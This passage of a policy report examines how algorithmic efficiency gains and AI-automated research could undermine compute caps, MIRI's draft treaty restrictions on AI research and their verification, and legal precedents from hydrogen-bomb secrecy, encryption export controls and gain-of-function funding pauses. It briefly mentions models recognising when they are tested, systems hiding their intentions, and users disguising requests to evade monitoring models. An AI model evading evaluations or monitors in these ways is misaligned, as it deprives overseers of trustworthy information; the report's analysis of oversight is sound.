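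Anthropic has also built an index of how far AI has automated its research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how the company divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one was. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company made the ratings with its own models and has not published the task list or the individual scores, so outsiders cannot check the result.

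An experiment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that gains from automated research still diminish quickly. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in speed, but people kept finding improvements for longer. The agents' results come from a single run.

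Better AI can speed up research, which produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining if it continues with no growth in training compute, human staff or other outside inputs. This is close to the situation that a cap on training would create, so their condition matters even to a government that expects its cap to hold. In words, the condition is

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1.

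They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so each extra point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

The evidence so far suggests that each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The 9 percent figure assumes that the staff's fourfold estimate describes the whole productivity gain over that period (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold.

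But 9 percent is an average over those 16 points, and they expect each new point to bring a larger benefit than the last. If one of the two doublings that make up the fourfold gain had come in the last four points, each of those points would have been worth 19 percent, enough to pass the threshold. Even below the threshold, AI assistance can make algorithms improve faster than they would with human researchers alone.

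Tadepalli finds the question closer to evenly balanced. In his model, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI systems to take over a growing share of research tasks and also do more work with each unit of compute. If they improve only at tasks they can already do, the tasks left to humans limit progress. If they only learn new tasks, the same compute has to be spread over more work. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold, which puts efficiency growth barely above the required level. Automation seems to be advancing much faster than the model requires.

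When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. He stresses that this figure is not a probability. The result depends mostly on the yearly rate of efficiency progress, which a regulator also needs to know in order to set a cap. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of assumed rates and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

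His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, a laboratory with a fixed research budget could have millions of automated researchers waiting for the same few experiments. A government could tighten this bottleneck by limiting total research compute, but not by capping individual training runs.

A falling cap would provide less time if algorithms improved faster. Suppose automated research doubled the speed of progress, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year instead of threefold. Regulators trying to hold capability constant would then have about three and a half years, instead of seven, before they had to lower Aguirre's cap to the amount sixteen unmonitored H100s can compute in a year.

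## What limits on research have been proposed, and could they be verified?

A compute cap leaves researchers free to find better algorithms, and each improvement brings the cap closer to a level too low for inspectors to police. In MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research as well as training. They call research bans controversial and "normally a bad idea", but argue that continued research could defeat a cap through steady yearly gains, sudden jumps, or new kinds of AI that need far less compute.

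### Why a cap might need a research ban

The argument from steady gains is that as algorithms improved, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters, until home computers could train dangerous models. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving under a cap and that training a dangerous model doesn't require more compute than a home computer can provide. Continued progress is plausible because most of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier study came from small experiments, and there is no good evidence that the minimum compute requirement is that high. The exact rate of progress matters less, since slower progress would only postpone the problem. A government that wanted a short pause might manage by lowering the cap, but Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

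Their example of a sudden jump is the transformer, which by one estimate was worth about two years of average progress. They particularly fear a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning or of the computation a model uses when answering. Their concern assumes that governments would learn of the discovery too late. If algorithms became exactly three times more efficient every year, governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was weakening. A cap with a tenfold safety margin could absorb one advance as large as the transformer, and the Director-General could lower the cap at once. But these precautions would be useless if a laboratory trained a dangerous model with the new method before telling anyone.

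The argument about new kinds of AI is the most speculative. Nearly all leading systems use deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data. Scher and colleagues think alternatives, such as AI modelled on the brain, fast genetic algorithms and older AI based on explicit rules, would probably need far less compute. They give no example of such a system catching up with deep learning, but they argue that much better methods should be possible because people learn from much less data than current models do.

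If there is an alternative training method that needs little compute, governments cannot solve the problem by lowering the cap, because the dangerous training run might already fit on an ordinary computer. Only a limit on research could prevent such a run. Scher and colleagues concede that this kind of research might take only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, so inspectors are least likely to find it.

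### What the draft restricts

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. In software, it covers training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute it needs. It also covers methods for spreading a training run over many sites or evading the compute thresholds. In hardware, it covers better AI chip designs and manufacturing methods, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide.

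Under the draft, research on a particular application remains legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive abilities. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

A Research Controls division within the agreement's technical body would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Researchers could continue controlled work if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The prohibitions cover many kinds of help so that nobody can avoid the ban by dividing the work between countries, for example if a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

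Every member country would send a representative to the division, which would answer researchers' questions and could redraw the boundaries. The Director-General's thirty-day emergency power and the American and Chinese vetoes would apply here as they do to the compute thresholds. A government whose companies led a line of research would have a reason to veto a ban on it.

### The list of approved techniques

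Developers who train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also be limited to techniques on a list that the technical body maintains. The list covers network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting or generating data, and ways of dividing the work among chips. Inspectors would check the training code against the list before approving a run. Any new method would be unlawful above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body approved it. Below that level, developers could use any method unless the research behind it was banned.

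Unlike a cap alone, the list would keep algorithmic efficiency in these larger runs roughly constant, provided developers used only methods that existed when the agreement began. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would then keep permitting about the same capability. Regulators would have to lower it only to account for secret training or for better ways of combining approved methods.

The list would not stop two kinds of progress. Researchers could still discover new methods in small runs that nobody inspects, even if the research was illegal. The list also leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompting. Scher and colleagues recognise that a new prompting method could make an old model much more capable, so they want the technical body to keep testing existing models.

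### Three borderline cases

Aaron Scher acknowledges in his talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that distinguishing benign AI work from dangerous work would be difficult. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the difficulties.

Suppose a university group develops a better optimiser, the rule that decides how much to change each parameter during training, and it reduces the compute needed by 30 percent. That may not be a "dramatic" reduction under Article VIII, but five separate improvements of that size could together reduce the compute nearly sixfold (1 / 0.7^5 ≈ 5.9). In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, most individual changes saved less than a factor of two, so a ban on only dramatic savings would still allow most of them.

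In the notes to the article, Scher and colleagues are stricter, writing that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AIs more efficient to train. The optimiser would then be restricted even if the group had developed it for analysing X-rays, because it would probably work on language models too. Under either interpretation, nobody could use it in training runs above 10^22 FLOP without approval.

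Data-filtering methods are harder to classify. A filter that removes instructions for making weapons from the training text makes a model safer, but a very similar filter that keeps only the clearest explanations makes it more capable. Inspectors could reject an unapproved filter they found in the training code, but a developer could filter the text elsewhere and submit the result as an ordinary collection of web pages.

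Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, acknowledges that improvements to data are hard to detect and even to define. He suggests simpler rules, such as limiting how much AI-generated text developers may use, which models may produce it, or which subjects the data may cover. These rules would not stop a developer from choosing better web pages to train on, which is a large gap if Patel and Han are right that most recent progress in pre-training comes from data.

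Suppose a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, finds that part of a network does nothing useful early in training. Developers could leave that part out at first and halve the compute they need for training. Scher and colleagues want safety research to continue during the halt, and the project would probably have been legal when it began, but Article VIII is meant to suppress this kind of shortcut.

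Article IX requires each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries, so the researcher would presumably report this one that way. The Research Controls division could then decide what to publish. The division might be able to remove the shortcut from the paper if it were a side remark, but not if it followed directly from the main finding. Reviewing the research plan earlier might not have helped because, as Scher notes, it is inherently hard to predict what a project will lead to.

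### How many people would governments have to watch?

MIRI's case for verification relies partly on how few people can advance frontier AI. In the draft's summary, Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The table gives the estimates behind this range.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 |
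| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

Scher and colleagues estimated the number of technical staff by adding up the people credited in publications about six leading models, which gave 2,708. They raised the figure to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI that publish too little about their contributors.

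Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people, and Barnett adds that a state would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme unnoticed. But people can discover more efficient methods without having worked at a leading company. About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed on eight H100s, and many of the 70,000 conference attendees might be able to run experiments of that size. A halt lasting decades would also have to cover people who are still at school today.

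### Looking for forbidden research

Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working in related fields. Each interviewee's government could observe the interview to prevent misconduct. The two countries would also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in organisations whose legal work closely resembled banned research.

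Scher lists 28 measures that could support these rules. For known AI companies, he favours automated checks of the code their staff write. An AI model could flag a new training algorithm and report only the violation, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. The company would have to prove that all its code went through the check, and inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could trick the model. Companies could also register their research plans in advance, which would mainly prevent accidental violations.

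Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective measures against secret projects, which would not submit their code. Article X of the draft prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them and their families asylum. Scher would also consider financial rewards for whistleblowers, which the draft omits because governments might see them as payment to citizens for betraying their own country.

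Intelligence agencies could look for suspicious recruitment or AI chip rentals, or read what rule-breakers publish. But Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes. The only physically noticeable inputs are chips and data centres, and research needs relatively few chips.

Inspectors have a better chance of detecting banned research when a secret group tries to use its discovery. Suppose the group develops a new method on a few hidden chips, then wants to train a much larger model. The largest clusters are all monitored, so the group must either submit its code to inspectors or find a large cluster that isn't monitored. If it submits the code, the unapproved method is evidence that somebody has done banned research. This check seems the most useful of the 28 because inspectors don't have to find the original experiment. It fails if the group also has enough secret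 chips for the final run.

Inspectors could also test new models for unexplained improvements. If compute and methods are supposed to stay the same, a sudden rise in capability suggests someone has broken the rules. Scher would treat such a result only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

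A ban could slow research considerably even if some people evaded it. Scher's informal and speculative estimate is that it would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, since most people and investors obey the law. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce a threefold yearly gain in efficiency to about 12 percent. A hundredfold gain would then take 42 years instead of 4.2. That gain would be enough for sixteen unmonitored H100s to do in a week what once took them two years. Progress might slow less than this, because the remaining tenth could include some of the best researchers or a state programme with its own chips, and AI systems could replace some of the missing people.

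### Where verification could fail

Barnett describes three ways research restrictions could fail. First, researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The MIRI draft would restrict sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would make it difficult to train a large model there. But researchers could still run experiments on eight chips and publish their results for anyone to use.

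States could also run classified research programmes. A government that keeps foreign inspectors out of its military data centres may well keep them out of secret laboratories too. Barnett points out that this is a problem even if no such laboratory exists, because rival governments need a way to confirm that none does. Article X lets the Executive Council order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But every Council member has to agree, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other government still would not know what was inside the site.

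The most serious failure would come from AI systems that can do the research themselves. According to a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, most AI research currently needs both human experts and compute, but a secret project with capable enough AI would need only compute. Interviews and employment records would then be much less useful for detecting the project. When the draft was written, it was not obvious that existing models could advance the research substantially. That assumption looks weaker after Anthropic's 2026 figures on automated research, though outsiders cannot check them.

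Governments could respond by monitoring what AI models do. Scher suggests scanning requests and answers for forbidden research, or letting monitored chips run only approved models. Closely monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people. But users could disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that a small hidden cluster might be enough. A secret project would also need a copy of a capable model, but many models are free to download, and Scher doubts that companies' security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing others.

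He also considers preventing developers from training such models at all. A treaty could, for instance, limit computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research. These rules would not affect existing models, and testers cannot yet establish the most a model can do.

Barnett rates a failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse. Governments could tighten the rules or persuade another country to join, but they could not undo discoveries made in the meantime.

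### Caps without a general research ban

Aguirre proposes a compute cap without a general ban on research. His proposed strict liability could discourage a company from building a highly capable and autonomous general AI, even one that needed little compute. Liability would have less effect on a foreign government, or on a small group that could never pay for the damage. Researchers could also keep publishing more efficient methods, so Aguirre's agency would have to keep lowering the cap until the cap became unenforceable. His limit on operating speed would do little to stop automated research, since it still allows about 100,000 H100s.

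Governments could instead adopt MIRI's list of approved techniques without banning research. Scientists could study and publish new methods, but developers would need approval to use them in monitored runs. This would slow the growth of capabilities in declared training while leaving most research unrestricted. However, every published improvement would also help people training models on unmonitored chips.

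Secrecy would address part of that problem. Governments could require AI companies to protect their algorithms and data better, or review papers on sensitive topics before publication. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with limits on publishing and funding. If the leading laboratories leaked nothing, outsiders would know only what the open-source community knew, which Scher thinks might be several months behind the frontier.

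Keeping new methods secret would mainly slow catch-up progress, so it would be most useful for a cap against a danger that already exists. It would not stop the leading laboratory from making its own models more capable under the cap. The delay would be temporary, because outsiders can make the same discoveries, and Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Secrecy would also make it harder for regulators to see how fast algorithms were improving, so laboratories would have to report their new methods to regulators confidentially.

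*Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the legal risks under American law of two other measures: classifying AI research to restrict who can see it, and requiring a license to release dangerous models. Classification could keep a dangerous method from spreading, but a laboratory allowed to see it could still use it. If a license were required only for release, a company could train a more capable model below the compute cap and use it internally to develop better algorithms.

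## What would restricting research cost, and what do earlier restrictions show?

Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's agreement, accept that limits on AI research would stop some work that nearly everyone would like to see. They concede that the agreement gives up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, could expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors, and creates some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They hope the research ban will do negligible damage outside AI, but expect it to be fairly broad within the field.

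### Cheaper and less energy-hungry AI

A method that halves the operations needed for training also roughly halves the electricity used. OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, and an H100 draws 700 watts, so the chips consumed about 1,470 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. Such a method would have saved about 735 megawatt-hours on this one medium-sized model. The MIRI draft would restrict such a method, along with more efficient AI chips. For chips, the energy saving is itself a reason for the restriction, since it would help to hide a data centre.

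The draft is less clear about research that makes finished models cheaper to run. Article VIII mentions only training methods, but its notes also include advances in the algorithms a model uses when answering. The reason for including them is that if answers cost half as much, a user can buy twice as much reasoning for the same money, which may let an old model solve harder problems. But the same research could let a hospital run a diagnostic model on its own computers.

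Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models, factories could keep making AI chips, and researchers could keep developing specialised systems. That would preserve many of AI's current benefits. But the restrictions would still sacrifice the benefits of efficiency research, because those benefits and the danger both come from needing fewer operations.

A long halt would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett) writes in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) that such systems might make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for disease and ageing. Much of the harm from a delay would fall on people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a delay of more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point.

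Matthew Barnett objects that Bostrom's conclusion depends on four assumptions: that twice the resources produce twice the value, that new people can replace those now alive without moral loss, that a long delay would not change how good the eventual civilisation would be, and that benefits in the far future count as much as benefits now. He finds none of them overwhelmingly convincing.

Scher and colleagues don't need all four, because they think the people alive now are in danger too. They cite estimates of around a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction and call that unacceptable. Anyone who agrees with the estimate will probably accept losing some useful science, but someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand has good reason to refuse. We can't determine which of them is right from research on algorithmic efficiency.

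### Safety work that overlaps with capability work

The draft agreement depends on safety research succeeding. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, with a record of solving problems over several years. If a research ban slowed this work, both the halt and the ban would last longer.

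Matthew Barnett gives an example of capability research from which people also learned something about safety. Early arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe assumed that human values would be very hard to specify to a machine. He argues that by 2023 GPT-4 understood most of the nuances of ordinary morality about as well as an adult does, perhaps as a side effect of becoming more capable. This is only partly reassuring, because a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. But researchers learned about this understanding by building a more capable model, which the draft would prevent.

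Scher and colleagues accept that more capable systems would have a better chance of solving alignment problems, but argue that they would also be more dangerous to create and that the first general AI might be neither aligned nor controllable. They therefore want people to work on alignment slowly, without relying on more advanced AI. Under their proposal, a project with both safety and capability benefits could continue as controlled research, monitored by the government.

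That seems a reasonable way to handle projects whose risks are visible at the start. It would still take up researchers' time, and some would avoid promising topics for fear of losing the right to publish. Deciding how to end the halt would be harder. Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an AI system safe in six months, or even in decades, if the system might be hiding its intentions. Governments would have to accept weaker evidence, and the draft leaves open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions.

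### Watching researchers

To enforce a research ban, governments would have to punish people as well as monitor them. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

The forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues against a global pause partly because the institutions needed to enforce one would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny, which it considers an existential catastrophe.

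Scher and colleagues agree that a government could abuse its power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. But they think uncontrolled development carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. As things stand, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, perhaps in partnership with government agencies. If its developers managed to align the system, between one and ten people might control an unrivalled source of economic and military power. A halt would give governments time to set up institutions that could share or limit that power. Scher and colleagues add that narrow legal authority, control by several countries and public reporting would make the monitoring harder to abuse.

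This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and would belong to whoever built it first. If it is many decades away, or if several rivals would reach it together, governments would gain intrusive powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened. Scher and colleagues also point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications, but this doesn't show that a government can be trusted to do such things well.

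Paying researchers to avoid restricted topics may reduce the need to monitor them. In 1994, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work and give them less reason to sell their skills. Paying $1 million a year to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could afford. But the payments would not reach the tens of thousands of other researchers who might find a better method, or deter people who would do the work for nothing.

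### Would an indefinite halt need a global police state?

Matthew Barnett's main objection is about long-term enforcement. He thinks there is a 10 to 50 percent chance that society will restrict advanced AI with no fixed end date and delay it by more than ten years. He argues that such a delay could last beyond a few decades only if governments built something like a worldwide police state, though he calls this uncertain.

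Without a world government, he expects some country to try to develop advanced AI even if all the others hold back. He compares this to tax havens, which survive because individual countries profit from them, though most governments would like to prevent them. A country that developed advanced AI alone could gain much more than a tax haven does.

He then argues that cheating on an international ban would become cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If the ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000 percent, ordinary hardware progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Algorithms would also improve, mostly through small experiments and ideas shared online. He concludes that halting these improvements would take global monitoring and a police force that suppressed what people normally regard as free speech.

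To show how far this might go, he quotes Bostrom's description of a "freedom tag", a mandatory collar for everyone, with cameras and microphones, that alerts the authorities to suspicious behaviour. He also worries that the damage would outlast the halt. Decades after reunification, East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, and a population that had lived under global surveillance might also keep some of its habits.

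The argument is weaker for a shorter or less complete halt. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, although they fear it would not be enough. Scher informally estimates that a ban could greatly slow algorithmic progress, even without invasive surveillance, just because most people obey the law.

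The draft's restrictions on hardware would also delay the fall in chip prices. The draft limits unmonitored clusters by computing capacity, so cheaper chips would not raise the limit, but they would make an illegal cluster less expensive.

States that refuse to cooperate support Matthew Barnett's case better than individual researchers do. The draft begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions against these states, but allows countries to escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. A ten-year halt that tolerated some leaks might need only ordinary policing at home and strong pressure abroad. Barnett is probably right that a century-long halt with almost no leaks would need much more.

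A government might not be able to choose in advance how long a moratorium lasts. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. By contrast, biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly quickly. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, they agreed on voluntary guidelines that allowed most work but prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Matthew Barnett expects an AI moratorium to last longer by default, because capabilities could jump suddenly when it ends and there is no accepted test of safety.

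### The hydrogen bomb and the Progressive case

The United States has restricted nuclear information since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act covers data on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, and on the production of nuclear material and its use for energy. Such data is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Officials then decide what to release. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies build a civilian nuclear industry, which required sharing some of the secrets with them. Violators can face fines and prison sentences, and the government can ask a court to block publication.

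The government did so in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for The Progressive, a small monthly magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite it, but the magazine refused.

Under the First Amendment, American courts apply a heavy presumption against prior restraints, which are orders that stop publication in advance. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) nevertheless sided with the government because he found that the article contained previously unpublished concepts vital to the bomb. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had allowed newspapers to print in 1971. Those papers described past events,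 and the government had not shown how they harmed national security. This time, a specific statute also prohibited the disclosure.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. The country would still need a large industry and a group of skilled scientists, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." To show how long a simple mistake can delay people, he noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an elementary part of the chain reaction out of their equation, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

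He justified the order by citing a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct the mistake, whereas wrongly ruling against the government could result in nuclear annihilation. Scher and colleagues use the same reasoning when they prefer a training threshold that is too low to one that is too high.

The restraint lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government gave up after other publications printed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. Morland's article appeared in the magazine's November 1979 issue, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Because the case was dropped, no higher court decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own ideas as born secret.

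Secrecy therefore failed to contain the design once an outsider had pieced it together. Yet Warren noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. By then, at least, a lack of industrial capacity and expertise seems to have limited the bomb's spread more than the secrecy of the design did.

### Four pages of encryption code

Encryption turns a message into text that only the intended reader can decipher. Until 1996, the State Department controlled encryption software as a munition, because foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could use it to hide their communications from American intelligence. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, officials could also forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions, and they issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography patents.

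Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle that took up less than four printed pages, and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him he needed an export licence for the program, a set of instructions in English and the academic paper describing the method, although they later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995.

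The Commerce Department took over the licensing of non-military encryption at the end of 1996, but its rules were hardly less strict. A programmer needed a licence to put encryption code on the internet where foreigners could read it. Officials could refuse a licence whenever publication might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, unless they referred the application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court. Anyone could publish the same code on paper, though the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that could easily be scanned into a computer.

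In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Judges Fletcher and Bright ruled against the government, and Judge Nelson dissented. The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, not the ideas in it. Fletcher wrote for the majority that cryptographers use source code to explain their methods to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, and that code does not lose its protection as speech just because a computer can also use it.

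The majority then asked whether the licensing system had enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court had set three conditions for requiring a licence to speak: the official must decide within a short fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to suppress speech. The encryption rules failed the first two, so Fletcher did not need to decide whether the third applied.

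The appeals court withdrew that ruling and agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules on open-source encryption before it could do so. Bernstein still thought the new rules were too strict. In 2003 a district judge found that he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

The controls deterred some people. Peter Junger said that he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and software vendors told a national study that they avoided criticising the regulators who ruled on their applications. But some programmers published encryption software online, where people abroad could copy it. One of them, Philip Zimmermann, came under criminal investigation. The government exempted other software that was already available from foreign sources but refused to do the same for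 encryption, so Americans could need permission to publish something that foreigners already had.

Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to expose a gap in the export rules. The rules restricted encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are commonly used to check that nobody has altered a file. Snuffle turned almost any hash function into an encryption method. A ban on AI training methods would have similar gaps. An advance in general mathematics or statistics might, with a few lines of extra code, reduce the compute needed for training. A regulator who tried to close every such gap would end up restricting much more than AI.

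### What American law might allow for AI

Neither case settles how American courts would treat a ban on AI research, but together they suggest that the outcome would depend on what the ban forbids. MIRI's proposed ban on publishing or teaching certain research resembles the restriction on Bernstein, since a training method is also an idea that researchers express in equations and code.

To stop a publication on national security grounds, the government would have to show that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. That would be hard to show for a paper that reduces the compute needed for training by 30 percent, because the danger comes from many such papers over several years. The government would have a better case for blocking a paper on how to train a dangerous model on home computers. Even then, the method could not already be public, and the government would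 have to persuade a judge that the danger was as real as that of a hydrogen bomb.

A licensing system for AI papers would need clear criteria, short deadlines and access to the courts. MIRI's proposed Research Controls division could redraw its categories, which would help it respond to new algorithms, but this freedom resembles the open-ended discretion that the Bernstein majority rejected.

Requiring approval for large training runs looks easier to defend. Fletcher and colleagues contrasted the encryption rules with building-permit laws, which officials could misuse against a newspaper but which offer few opportunities for censorship. A rule about what someone may run on thousands of chips is closer to a building permit than to a licence to publish. This suggests that the free-speech objection is serious for a ban on publication but much weaker for MIRI's list of approved training techniques,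 provided that researchers may still discuss techniques that aren't on it.

### A pause in funding for dangerous virus research

Governments can also slow research by declining to pay for it. In gain-of-function experiments, scientists give a virus new abilities to study them. A year-long moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research began in 2012 because two groups had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Supporters said the work helped them judge which viruses might cause a pandemic. Critics feared that an enhanced virus might escape or that someone might misuse the results.

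In October 2014, the American government paused federal funding for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful, or more easily transmitted through the air between mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the pause to review the risks and benefits and design a permanent policy. Because the pause worked by withholding federal money, nobody had to search laboratories for illegal work, but it did not bind laboratories with private or foreign funding.

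The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS introduced a system for reviewing individual projects, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). Reviewers had to judge whether the likely benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. They could also require changes to an experiment.

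HHS lists only three projects that went through this system. Two had passed scientific review in 2013, but under the pause the researchers could not spend their funding on these experiments, only on other work. Both projects received approval with changes, and the funding agency released the money in 2019. Reviewers approved part of the third project that same year, but the agency chose to fund safer alternatives instead.

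The policy shows that a government can stop a narrow kind of research for several years and later allow some of it to resume. But it left open how to handle publication, which matters because making a laboratory safer does not make a published method harder to copy. When the pause ended, some experts complained that the new system did not explain how to report risky findings responsibly in journals, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

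### How algorithmic research compares

The table compares the three precedents with research on AI algorithms. Apart from the figures, the entries are rough judgments.

| Field | Physical bottleneck | Number of researchers | Commercial value | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bombs | Nuclear material and heavy industry | Small, mostly in government programmes | Low for weapon designs, higher for nuclear power | Designs are easy to copy, bombs are not |
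| Encryption | An ordinary computer | Large, in universities and software companies | High | A few pages of code |
| Gain-of-function | Specialised laboratories and dangerous viruses | Small, with three projects reviewed by 2019 | Low | Methods are easy to copy, but need a laboratory |
| AI algorithms | Large clusters for the biggest runs, eight H100s for many experiments | About 5,000 at top companies, 70,000 at conferences | Very high | A paper or a short program |

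Finding a better algorithm is more like encryption research than like building bombs. Many experiments need only a few chips, thousands of people have the skills, and nobody can take back a method once it is online. Controls on encryption discouraged some publication, but they did not keep people abroad from getting the technology.

Using a better algorithm in a very large training run is more like a nuclear programme, because it takes thousands of specialised chips that inspectors have some chance of finding. If better algorithms reduced that to a few chips, governments would lose the kind of bottleneck that kept the number of countries with hydrogen bombs low.

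Commercial value sets AI apart from weapons design and virus research. If a training run costs $300 million, a method that saves 30 percent of the compute is worth $90 million to the company on that run alone. Companies would lobby against a ban on such research and have strong reasons to test the ban's limits. But they already keep their best methods secret from competitors, so they would resist a rule that only required secrecy less than one that stopped them from using what they had found.

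Funding restrictions would have less effect on AI than they had on virus research, because private companies pay for much of the leading work. A government could still stop paying for efficiency research at universities, where much of the openly published work takes place. This would raise fewer constitutional problems than censorship, and would slow the spread of new methods more than it would slow the leading companies.
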